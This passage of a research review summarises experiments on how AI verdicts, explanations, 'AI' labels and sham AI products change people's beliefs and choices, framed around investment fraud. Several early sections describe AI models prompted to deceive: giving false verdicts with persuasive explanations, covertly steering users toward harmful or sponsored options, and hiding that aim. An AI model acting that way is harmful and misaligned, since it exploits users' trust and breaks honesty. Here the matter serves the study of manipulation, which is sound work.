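Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, compared AI verdicts with and without explanations. Their 1,192 American participants each rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), and after each rating they saw feedback from an AI and could revise their answer. About half the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only a verdict that the statement was true or false, and others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. The explanations often cited specific details. For example,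 one supported a false headline that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour for a campaign with a different name.

The paper's main results come from the 589 participants who rated news headlines. An incorrect verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the combined effect.

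Jones's one-line hints had much less influence than conversations, so the two studies seem to disagree about how much a bare AI answer can influence people. Differences between the tasks probably explain some of this. Readers often have no idea whether an obscure headline is true, and moving a slider slightly commits them to little, whereas Jones's students had to abandon an answer they were 95% sure of. GPT-3's one-sentence explanations were also weaker than a live conversation with GPT-4.5. For fraud, the comparison suggests that "our AI has verified this" could be enough when people have no opinion, but that a scammer would need to argue with someone who has a firm view.

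We can't tell from this study whether the bare verdict was persuasive because of the AI's reputation, since nobody received the same verdict from a human or an unnamed source. Danry and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings would apply to deceptive explanations written by people. People who trusted the AI more did change their beliefs more after a bare false verdict, and adding an explanation did not make trust matter more. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so people may have reported trusting the AI because they had just been following it.

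The content of the explanations clearly made some difference, since people believed a false headline 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation did not logically support its verdict. But people who said they knew more about the topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after the AI explained it.

The trivia half of the study is harder to rely on. In one of the paper's examples, the AI correctly says in the "deceptive" explanation that an aircraft's black box is bright orange, and in the "honest" one that it is painted matte black.

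### Advisers with a hidden aim

An adviser can also be competent but work for someone else. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral version tried to help the user. The manipulative version secretly tried to steer the user towards one harmful option. Under its instructions, it would earn 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the best one. The third version had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three received the participant's personality scores.

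Some participants faced emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend, and others made purchases, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss medication. Each purchase had four options, one of which was the best fit. Another resembled an online scam, with an unusually low price, few or no reviews, and pre-order from the supplier's website as the only way to buy. The other two exceeded the buyer's budget, either at once or through subscription fees. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

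In the purchasing decisions, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative version and 28.3% with the neutral one. The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, so the gap is either 33 or 27 points. People switched to the best option in 5.3% of cases with the manipulative version and 31.7% with the neutral one. Giving the AI the list of tactics did not make it more successful, with harmful moves in 59.6% of cases. In the emotional problems, harmful moves were rarer, at 42.3% with the manipulative version and 12.8% with the neutral one.

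Every participant talked to an AI, so the difference between the versions came from what the AI said, not from its being an AI. Sabour and colleagues suggest that people were more vulnerable in the purchases than in the emotional problems because they see AI as objective about numbers. Their study cannot show this because it had no human adviser and the two kinds of task differed in many other ways. Participants with more trust in AI made slightly worse purchases, but the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The choices were hypothetical.

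Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, gave people a more realistic choice. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to a chatbot running one of five advanced models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

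| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

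Accuracy here means the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

This experiment separates the effect of a chatbot's words from the effect of AI's reputation better than most. Replacing the search page with a chatbot that described every book neutrally raised the choice of sponsored books by 4.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the same chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points, so almost all the steering came from what the chatbot said. AI's reputation may still have made those words more effective, since people might have trusted the same pitch less from a human salesperson, but the experiment had no human salesperson for comparison.

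The chatbots praised the sponsored books in terms tailored to the reader, and gave the other books short, flat descriptions or added warnings about them. Disparaging the other books was more strongly associated with success than praising the sponsored ones, though the researchers did not control which tactics the models used. Invented claims were only about three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in the others, so checking each claim for accuracy would have missed most of the manipulation.

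The purchases were small, since the ebooks cost less than $10, and Salvi and colleagues leave open whether the effect would extend to financial products. The experiment may underestimate the danger in one respect, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and a real advertiser could match products to customers.

Commercial chatbots already give advice in a form that would make steering hard to notice. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, examined 1,536 answers that popular AI services gave to shopping questions. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference in 79% of its answers, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini and 2% for the AI summaries in Google Search. The recommended products often changed when the researchers asked again. A customer who asks only once may mistake a changeable answer for a considered opinion,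 though the changes aren't evidence of hidden sponsorship.

The user's own wording can sometimes undo the steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models and found that adding a request for a table, about two dozen words long, removed the bias towards sponsored products in all of them. However, it names harmful sponsored products as an exception that matters for policy, and people have to suspect steering before they think to ask. The request also does little against a fraudster who built the chatbot and can decide what goes in the table.

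### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Few people in these experiments suspected anything. When Salvi's chatbot was instructed to persuade, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias. Those who did could usually identify the sponsored books, as 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. The main failure was that most people did not consider that the chatbot might be selling something.

Sabour's participants were similarly unsuspecting. When making purchases, 86.8% of those who talked to the manipulative version found it helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked. That share rose to 28.9% for the version with a list of tactics, so the tactics made the AI easier to catch, but they didn't make it more successful.

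Even people who sense a problem often don't act on it. In the OSC's trial, participants trusted unsound advice from Kai, the AI adviser, 2.8% less than sound advice from Alex, the human adviser. Unsound advice from Alex also lost some trust when Alex used the AI tool, but not when Alex worked alone. Yet participants followed the unsound advice to a similar degree in all three cases. Bad advice seems to reduce trust in an AI slightly more than trust in a person, without detectably reducing the AI's influence.

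Jones's students showed the same gap between opinion and behaviour. Those who saw the answers rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet it had just changed the minds of 61% of them. When students in the second experiment weren't shown the answers, they resisted false claims better than true ones during the opening chats, so they must have noticed some of the errors. But they were just as easy to persuade in the final chat as students whose adviser had always been right. They seem to have rejected individual claims without concluding that the adviser was unreliable.

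Self-rated expertise in a subject didn't protect people from Jones's advisers, but enjoying effortful thinking helped somewhat. Being confident in the correct answer also helped. An adviser arguing for a false answer would win over an estimated 82% of people who were 50% sure of the correct one and 60% of those who were 90% sure. Someone new to investing has little of that confidence.

Telling people about the manipulation afterwards had little effect on their choices. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their chosen book for $1, then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, and most people who had kept it the first time did so again. They may have liked the book, whereas an investor who learns that a fund doesn't exist has a much stronger reason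 to reverse the decision.

People are also bad at telling an AI that makes mistakes from one that works against them. Jones and colleagues asked students whether the always-wrong adviser had made errors or been instructed to mislead them. The students rated the two explanations almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, though the second was correct. A fraudster could exploit this by blaming losses on a bug in the trading software. Customers who believe this may wait for an update instead of trying to withdraw their money, as they would if they suspected theft.

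## Does calling a product "AI" change what people expect of it?

A company selling trading software can call it a program, an algorithm, a statistical model or an AI without changing its code. Most of the experiments so far compared an AI with a person or with an unnamed source, so they don't show how much a seller gains from the word "AI" itself. Other researchers have tested this by keeping a system the same and changing only its name or description. In their experiments, calling a system "AI" often raised people's expectations but had little effect on what they did or achieved.

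### Ten names for a system

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave each of 397 people, most of them British, one of ten terms, such as "computer", "algorithm", "robot", "sophisticated statistical model" or "artificial intelligence", and no other information. Participants rated whatever the term brought to mind on qualities such as competence, complexity and familiarity.

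People rated "artificial intelligence" as more competent than "algorithm", "automated system", "decision support system", "sophisticated statistical model" and even "machine learning", the technique behind most modern AI. They also gave "computer" and "computer program" relatively high competence ratings. They rated AI as more complex than a computer and more humanlike than most of the other terms. The choice of term explained 18% of the variation in competence ratings and 11% in complexity ratings.

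The advantage disappeared when the same participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the system would do 13 specific tasks worse or better than a human. None of the other nine terms differed from "artificial intelligence" by more than 0.14 points, and none of those differences was statistically significant. The task mattered far more, with a gap of about 1.8 points between predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. That fits the earlier evidence that people's preferences depend on whether a task seems to suit a machine. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human may have led people to treat every term as "not a human".

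A second study, with 622 people, described the system either assigning a factory worker to check a machine or judging a call-centre worker's performance from recordings of calls. The researchers used six names for the system, and a further group read about a human manager. Overall, people rated the decision as fairer when it came from an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than from "artificial intelligence". They also trusted the algorithm, the statistical model and the "robot" more than the AI.

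Of the six names, "sophisticated statistical model" produced the most trust for judging the call-centre worker and the least for assigning the factory check. The name also affected trust more in the call-centre story, where average trust ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 out of 7, than in the factory story, where it ranged from 4.60 to 5.28. The study measured fairness and trust with one question each, and a seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just showed no effect of the name.

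So the same word made a system seem more capable and its decisions less trustworthy. The apparent competence may matter more to a fraudster, because the workers in these stories were subject to the system's decisions, while the buyer of a trading bot expects it to work for them. But Langer and colleagues recorded only opinions, and did so before ChatGPT changed what many people picture when they hear "AI".

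### "AI" and "learning" as labels on advice

A better opinion of a system doesn't necessarily lead people to rely on it more. In Leffrang and Mueller's study, for example, labels changed what people said about an algorithm without a matching change in how much of its advice they took, even though each participant responded to several labels, which makes a difference easier to detect. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) summarises the change in opinion as lower trust in systems labelled AI, which would match Langer's results.

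This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that the word "AI" makes people credulous, but it covers only one use of the word. Leffrang and Mueller's participants saw a number and could judge whether it looked reasonable. Someone buying a trading bot sees no advice before paying, so they have less besides the label to judge by.

A more specific label did change behaviour. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (Chacón, Kausel and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,167 participants, who had money at stake in financial or healthcare tasks. People used an algorithm more when a "learning" label emphasised that its predictions became more precise over time. Above a certain level of accuracy, further improvements also increased use of the labelled algorithm more than use of the unlabelled one.

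None of these experiments compares "AI" and "learning" directly, so any explanation for the difference is a guess. People may take "learning" as a claim about a product's future performance, and "AI" only as its category. Expecting a product to learn also gives people a reason to forgive early mistakes, which drove Dietvorst's participants away from a better forecaster. *Imperfections of Machine Learning* (Leffrang, 2025) describes a call-centre experiment in which people who watched an adviser steadily improve came to favour an algorithm they had at first been reluctant to use.

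Leffrang also reports that telling people about an algorithm's imperfections can reduce their aversion to it, based on ten experiments with 1,428 participants in total. A swindler could use both ideas, claiming that a "self-learning" bot that loses money in its first month is still in training, and admitting that it sometimes loses, which may make the rest of the pitch more believable. Neither tactic has been tested on a fraudulent product.

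### Sham AI in the laboratory

Some researchers tell participants that an AI is helping them with a task, provide no help, and compare the results with a condition in which participants expect no help. Any difference is an AI placebo effect, meaning a change in expectation, experience or performance caused only by the belief that an AI is helping. The method comes from drug trials, in which researchers give some patients a sugar pill to measure how much of an improvement is due to expectations.

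In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues had people unscramble 20 words online, with 45 seconds for each. They told one group that the puzzles would get easier after errors and harder after correct answers. They told another that a neural network would read their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam and adjust the difficulty to match their stress. A third group expected no adjustment. In fact, all three groups got the same 20 words in random order, and the webcam recorded nothing.

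The analysis covered 255 people and excluded those who misunderstood the instructions or barely tried. Before starting, the group with the error-based system expected to do better than the group without help, and afterwards it still thought it had. The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. Actual scores were nearly the same, at 71% of puzzles solved with the error-based system, 68% with the webcam system and 71% with no help.

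A second experiment was better able to detect an effect of the webcam story, because each of the 75 people analysed tried both conditions. After solving five puzzles to "calibrate" the AI, they expected to solve about 24 of 40 puzzles with it and 21 without it. They solved about 24 (61%) in both conditions, so the sham AI had raised their forecasts to roughly what they could manage alone. Kosch and colleagues calculated that the scores were 7.7 times as likely if the story made no difference as if it did.

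People thought less of the system after trying it, and their ratings fell by more than a point on a seven-point scale from the start to the end of the second experiment. But ratings fell about equally in both conditions, so people still rated their performance higher with the sham AI after 40 puzzles in which it had done nothing.

It is less clear whether the "AI" label itself caused the effect. Both experiments compared a supposed AI with no help, and people might expect as much from a supposed human coach or an ordinary program. In the first experiment, the explanation that worked described a simple rule that participants could check for themselves, and the one describing a more mysterious neural network did no better. Participants also knew about the other conditions, so disappointment among those told they would get no help could explain some of the gap.

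### Telling people that the AI makes things worse

If expectations come from the description, an unfavorable description should lower them. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tested this in a laboratory with 64 people without a background in computer science. In each trial, a letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants chose which of two letters it had been. They did 200 trials with a sham AI that supposedly adjusted the pace to their stress, as measured by electrodes on their fingers, and 200 with the AI "inactive".

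Half the participants read that the system had improved performance and reduced stress in earlier users. The other half read that it had lowered performance and raised stress, and that it was unreliable and risky. The descriptions made no detectable difference to participants' forecasts. Averaged across estimates made before and after the task, participants thought they got 142 out of 200 answers right with the AI active and 130 without it.

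Participants also did slightly better with the sham AI. They took 604 milliseconds to respond on average with it and 611 without it, and their accuracy was 90.1% with it and 89.4% without it. This is a rare sign of a placebo effect on behaviour, but the effect is tiny. Practice alone made people 23 milliseconds faster between the first and second halves of the session.

When the researchers revealed the deception, 10 of the 64 participants said they had not believed in the AI and another 27 reported some suspicion, yet the effect didn't depend on whether participants had believed in it. Either people's doubts were partly hindsight or something other than belief made them quicker, such as being more alert when the screen showed an active system.

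The researchers then tested whether people had simply not taken in the warning. In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before going on. Those who could go on despite mistakes expected to get about 20 more answers right out of 200 with the AI than without it. Those who had to answer correctly expected a gain of only about 3, which was indistinguishable from zero. But even this group expected to be faster and do better overall with the AI, despite having just read that it would make them worse. One participant, reasoning from AI in general, had "no doubt that this one will do the same".

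This suggests that much of a seller's persuasion happens before the pitch, because people already have beliefs about AI and apply some of them to a product called "AI". However, the evidence comes from a harmless letter game, and people might take a bad report more seriously if their savings depended on it.

### An ordinary mouse sold as AI-assisted

Of these experiments, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) comes closest to testing a product on sale. Some companies market computer mice as AI-assisted when the AI is only a button that opens a chatbot. The researchers presented an ordinary wired HP mouse in three ways: as a plain mouse, as one whose software used AI to smooth and speed up the cursor, and as one that an AI adjusted using signals from a sensor under the user's other hand.

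To make the deception convincing, the researchers had participants sign a consent form for the software, watch it fail to connect at first because of a staged error, and take off their watches so as not to disturb the sensor. None suspected a trick, even when an interviewer asked about deception at the end.

The task was to click back and forth between two targets, 675 times in all. Fitts' law, a standard model of pointing, relates the time this takes to the difficulty of the movement, which in its original form is

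difficulty = log₂(2 × distance ÷ target width).

A target 2 cm wide and 16 cm away has a difficulty of log₂(16), or 4 bits. Someone who reaches it in 0.8 seconds has a throughput of 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 bits per second. The researchers adjusted the width for where each person's clicks landed, so that throughput reflected accuracy as well as speed.

Before each round, participants rated how well they expected to do compared with the other versions, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). The plain mouse averaged 3.61, the smoothing AI 5.57 and the sensor AI 5.64. Actual throughput was 5.54, 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second, respectively, and people missed 8–9% of targets with every version. Participants didn't report a lighter workload or better usability with either AI. The sensor version's usability score was about ten points lower than the plain mouse's on a 100-point scale, though that difference was not statistically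 reliable.

In interviews, however, participants called the smoothing version faster and more intuitive, and one liked not having to make hand movements as large. Either the standard questionnaire failed to pick up this impression, or people found improvements to mention once they were asked. One participant wondered whether practice explained the difference.

The researchers recruited 28 students aged 19 to 32, mostly through acquaintances of earlier recruits. Nearly all studied technical subjects. With that many people, the study had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but would probably have missed a gain as small as the one in Kloft's letter task. The rise in expectations was large enough to be clear even in this group, although the question invited people to say that the versions differed.

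### Why this suits a seller who is paid first

Customers pay based on what they expect of the mouse and find out how well it performs only after they buy it. Poor performance then limits what an honest company can gain from exaggeration, because disappointed customers return the product, write bad reviews and don't buy the next one. Someone who collects a deposit and disappears faces none of this, so they keep everything they gain from inflated expectations.

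The placebo experiments also suggest that using a product may not correct every customer's expectations of it. Kosch's participants kept some of their faith in an AI that had done nothing, even though they had their own scores to judge it by. Customers of a fake trading platform have only the balance it displays. Kloft and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people with high expectations of a sham AI took greater risks than they did without it. In an investment scam, that could mean larger deposits.

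The placebo experiments are limited evidence about fraud. None of them asked anyone to pay, and expecting to click faster is very different from trusting a stranger with money. Participants also encountered the sham AI in a study run by university researchers, who had no obvious reason to lie, whereas a fraudster has to establish that credibility first. Evidence on whether claims about AI attract money comes from other sources, such as share prices and fund flows.

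### When customers find out

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla tested whether customers punish a company that exaggerates its use of AI. They asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company that claimed either to use AI in its services or not to. In the scenario, the customers fell ill months later and the policy covered less than they had expected. They then learned whether the company had actually used AI to calculate their cover. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, their attitude to the company, how likely they were to renew and how betrayed they felt.

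| What the company claimed | What it did | Attitude | Likelihood of renewing | Betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI | Used AI | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Uses AI | Did not use AI | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Does not use AI | Used AI | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
| Does not use AI | Did not use AI | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared companies that lied about using AI with honest companies that made the same claims. A company that falsely claimed to use AI did about as badly as one that truthfully claimed it. But a company that falsely denied using AI did much worse than one that truthfully denied it, scoring 1.27 points lower on attitude. The researchers suggest that people have come to expect companies to boast about AI but find it sinister when they hide it.

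The table suggests that falsely claiming to use AI hurt the company. Two companies did not use AI and treated the customer the same way, but the one that claimed to use it scored almost a point lower on attitude (2.44 against 3.39) and was less likely to keep the customer. The attitude gap is nearly five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The false claim did no more harm than using AI and saying so. In health insurance, people seemed to prefer a company that had nothing to do with AI.

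The insurance setting limits what this implies for fraud. Few people would choose an insurer because an AI calculates their cover, so learning that a human did it would hardly disappoint them. Every participant had also just received a smaller payment than expected, which kept all the ratings low, so a lie could not lower them much further. In a trading-bot scam, by contrast, people buy because of the AI, and customers who learn that there was no AI usually learn at the same time that their money is gone.

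## Does an AI label make a message more or less believable?

A seller can attach AI to a message as well as to a product, by telling the audience that an AI wrote, recommended or checked it. Experiments on these labels seem to contradict each other: many find that people rate a text as slightly less accurate when they think an AI wrote it, some find no effect, and a few find that mentioning AI makes people more willing to believe or share false claims. Lawmakers in the EU and China also rely on such labels as a safeguard, but *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises research finding that labels can change how people judge unlabelled posts.

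### When the label says an AI wrote it

The best evidence on persuasion shows no effect of the label. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues described earlier, policy messages moved opinion by about the same amount with an AI label, a human label or no label. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they would share it. The researchers chose policies on which few people hold firm views, to give a label the best chance of mattering, and had enough participants to detect a gap of about three points between the AI and human labels. In their chatbot experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ruled out label effects larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

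Age was the only exception among the five characteristics that Gallegos and colleagues checked. Older participants responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.8). The result was barely statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.044). If the effect is real, a scammer targeting older people would do better to invent a human expert than an AI one.

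The null result may be partly due to the messages themselves. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to argue from evidence and expert endorsements, then corrected its factual errors by hand, and text like that may persuade readers whoever wrote it. A label may matter more when the arguments are weaker. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but strong arguments made up for part of the loss.

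Labels can also affect how much people learn from a message. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested this with 1,500 people who read public health messages. Those who knew from the start that an AI had produced the messages found them less credible and retained 17% less information, but the institution behind the messages kept its credibility. Readers who learned about the AI only afterwards trusted the institution substantially less. Similarly, customers in the insurance experiment reacted worst to a company that had hidden its use of AI.

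In the most representative of these experiments, an AI label made an article seem less accurate but didn't change support for the policy it described. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) surveyed 3,861 British adults from a panel that recruits from randomly chosen addresses. Most label experiments use volunteers from online panels, who may be more used to AI than the general public. Everyone read an article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the words "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

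People who saw the label rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in learning more about the policy, by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. Their support for the policy was almost identical, at 0.02 points lower (p = 0.62), and they were no more worried about misinformation online. However, Wang and colleagues measured support only after people had read the article, so it is unclear whether the article persuaded anyone, and therefore whether there was any persuasion for the label to weaken. The American experiment is better evidence on persuasion because its messages clearly changed minds, while the British one is better evidence on how accurate labelled text seems to the general public.

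Labelling a headline as AI-generated slightly lowers its ratings, whether the headline is true or false. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed nearly 2,000 Americans 16 headlines in the style of Facebook posts. Half the headlines were true, and each had a version written by a human and another written by ChatGPT. Participants rated either how accurate the headlines were or how likely they would be to share them. Labelling ChatGPT's headlines as AI-generated lowered their ratings by 0.17 points on a six-point scale, and the label also lowered ratings of headlines written by humans.

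The AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, much less than the 9.33 points for a label that said the headline was false. Without any label, people rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones. As in Osborne and Bailey's dating-advice study, the advantage of AI writing seems to be about as large as the penalty for labeling it as AI.

Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, combined 30 experiments and also found that readers find news slightly less credible when they think a machine wrote it.

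An AI label is more informative on a picture than on a text, because a photograph is evidence that an event happened and an AI-generated picture isn't. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans a real social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for a label that called the image manipulated. In the second, a label that combined "generated using artificial intelligence" with a warning that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Since every image was misleading, the experiments cannot show whether the labels would have made people doubt true claims.

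### A label that made false posts more believable

An experiment in China found the opposite for false claims. The researchers used GPT-4 to turn articles from an official rumour-debunking site into eight posts about food safety and the prevention of heart and eye disease, written in the style of Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Four posts gave the correct science and four presented the rumour as fact. The 433 participants rated the reliability of all eight from 1 to 5. Some posts, chosen at random, appeared under a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

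The notice lowered ratings of true posts by 0.21 points and raised ratings of false ones by about 0.71, a pattern the researchers call a truth-falsity crossover. Without the notice, people rated true posts 0.84 points above false ones. With it, they no longer distinguished the two, rating false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference within the range of chance.

The researchers explain this with the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut that machines are accurate, objective and free of motives. A false claim that sounds factual would benefit from this shortcut. A correct explanation would lose out because readers also see AI as cold and unaccountable, and value a human expert's judgment in explanations. On the food posts, the notice raised ratings of false claims by 1.42 points among people with a relatively favourable view of AI, and still raised them by 0.69 among people with a relatively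 unfavourable one.

There are good reasons not to generalise from this result. For a typical participant, the notice raised the ratings of the false food posts by about 1.05 points, which implies a gain of only about 0.37 for the disease posts. Each topic had just two false posts. More than half the participants were in their twenties, and 85% had a degree. The researchers also chose true posts that had scored well in a pretest and false posts that had scored badly. If the notice made people less sure of their own judgment, it would have pushed both sets of ratings towards the middle of the scale, producing at least part of the crossover. The word "detected" may also have suggested that someone had screened the post.

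In the experiments by Altay and Gilardi and by Wittenberg and colleagues, which were at least ten times as large and used more items, an AI label lowered belief in falsehoods. A fraudster who added "written by AI" to a false claim would therefore be more likely to lose a little credibility than to gain any, at least with American or British readers.

### Stories recommended by an AI

Labels that present AI as a recommender, by contrast, increased the sharing of both true and fake news in the three American experiments by Ma and colleagues mentioned earlier. In the first experiment, a label crediting the recommendation to a human expert had similar effects. Sharing of fake news also increased in the second experiment, which portrayed the AI as a more machine-like algorithm, and in the third, which repeated the test after generative AI had become common.

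The similar result for the human expert suggests that the endorsement mattered more than whether it came from an AI. The researchers think a recommendation from either source prompts quick, intuitive judgment instead of deliberate checking. If so, a fraudster could benefit about as much from "experts recommend" as from "our AI recommends", but would find an AI easier to invent because people don't expect it to have a face or a professional licence.

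*Unintended Consequences of Disclosing Recommendations by Artificial Intelligence versus Humans* (Ma, Huang and Dennis, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also measured belief. In two experiments, an AI's recommendation made people believe true stories less and left their belief in fake ones largely unchanged, while an expert's recommendation made them believe true stories more. People normally liked, commented on or shared the stories they believed, but belief mattered less when an AI had recommended the story. Their engagement then depended mainly on whether the story fitted their existing opinions.

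Both papers report that labelling AI recommendations does not help people resist fake news. For true news, the earlier paper concludes that the label reduces engagement, but the later one found more sharing with the label.

### An AI that checks the facts

An AI can also judge a message that someone else wrote. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw no fact-check, some saw ChatGPT's opinion of the headline, some could click to reveal that opinion, and some saw a fact-check written by a person.

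ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines. It called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13.

ChatGPT's opinions did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who always saw them than among people who saw no fact-check, a difference that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, almost entirely by making people believe more of the true headlines.

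ChatGPT's influence depended on its verdict. When it wrongly called a true headline false, the share of people who believed that headline fell by 12.75 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points (95% confidence interval 1.69 to 16.35), and willingness to share the headline rose by a similar amount. In its unsure answers, ChatGPT often described a claim as possible but added that it had no information about it, which readers may have taken as mild support. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the finding rests on only two headlines.

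When ChatGPT correctly judged a headline false, people who chose to see its opinion were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who left the opinion hidden. Participants made that choice themselves, so the most likely explanation is that many consulted the AI about stories they already believed and then ignored its answer. Someone already attracted to a fraudulent investment might use an AI checker in the same way.

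The experiment does not show whether people trust an AI fact-checker more or less than a human one. The human fact-checks opened with a clear verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation, while ChatGPT often hedged. The researchers also gathered the human group's data about a year after the rest and did not tell that group who had written the checks. Fact-checking tools that give clearer verdicts may do better. *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* cites studies in which AI ratings helped people reading news alone tell true news from false.

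*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) compared warnings on false information from the social media platform, other users, fact-checkers and an AI in an experiment with 2,049 participants. Warnings from every source reduced trust in the false information, and the AI's were modestly more effective than the others. The AI's warnings also caused the largest drop in willingness to share the information, while warnings from other users had no significant effect on sharing. People therefore seem willing to accept an AI's judgment, at least when it tells them to be careful.

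### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than they first appear to. The table groups them by what people learned about the AI and by whether the claim was true.

| What people learned about the AI | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims |
|---|---|---|
| It wrote the headline (Altay and Gilardi) | Lower | Lower |
| It made the image (Wittenberg and colleagues) | Not tested | Lower |
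| It wrote the post (Weibo-style experiment) | Lower | Higher |
| It recommended the story (Ma and colleagues, 2024) | Lower | About the same |
| It judged the headline false (DeVerna and colleagues) | Lower | No significant change |
| It was unsure about the headline (DeVerna and colleagues) | No significant change | Higher |

No label in the table made true claims more believable. The findings conflict on false claims. Researchers have suggested several reasons for this but have tested only some of them.

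The explanation researchers have tested most directly is that people respond to what they think the label means. In a second experiment with about 3,000 people, Altay and Gilardi told some participants that "AI-generated" meant AI had improved the text's clarity and style, others that it had written a first draft, and others that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label reduced ratings only among people who read the third definition or no definition. Readers who see an unexplained label therefore seem to assume that AI did everything. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes a similar result, in which people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced".

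Familiarity with AI seems to matter too. In the British experiment, Wang and colleagues had a random half of participants first read a short explanation of generative AI, which mentioned that news organisations had started using it. The accuracy penalty was 0.16 points smaller in this group, although the researchers had expected the explanation to make people more suspicious of the label. This implies a penalty of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. The survey took place in mid-2024, when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

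This may explain why Gallegos and colleagues found no accuracy penalty among online volunteers, who were relatively used to AI-written text. Their label also described an "expert AI model", which sounds more impressive than "ChatGPT", but neither team compared the two descriptions. If familiarity is the reason, the penalty should have shrunk since 2024 as more people have started using chatbots. Definitions and familiarity may explain why an AI label reduced a message's credibility in one study and not in another, but they don't explain why a label would make a false claim more believable.

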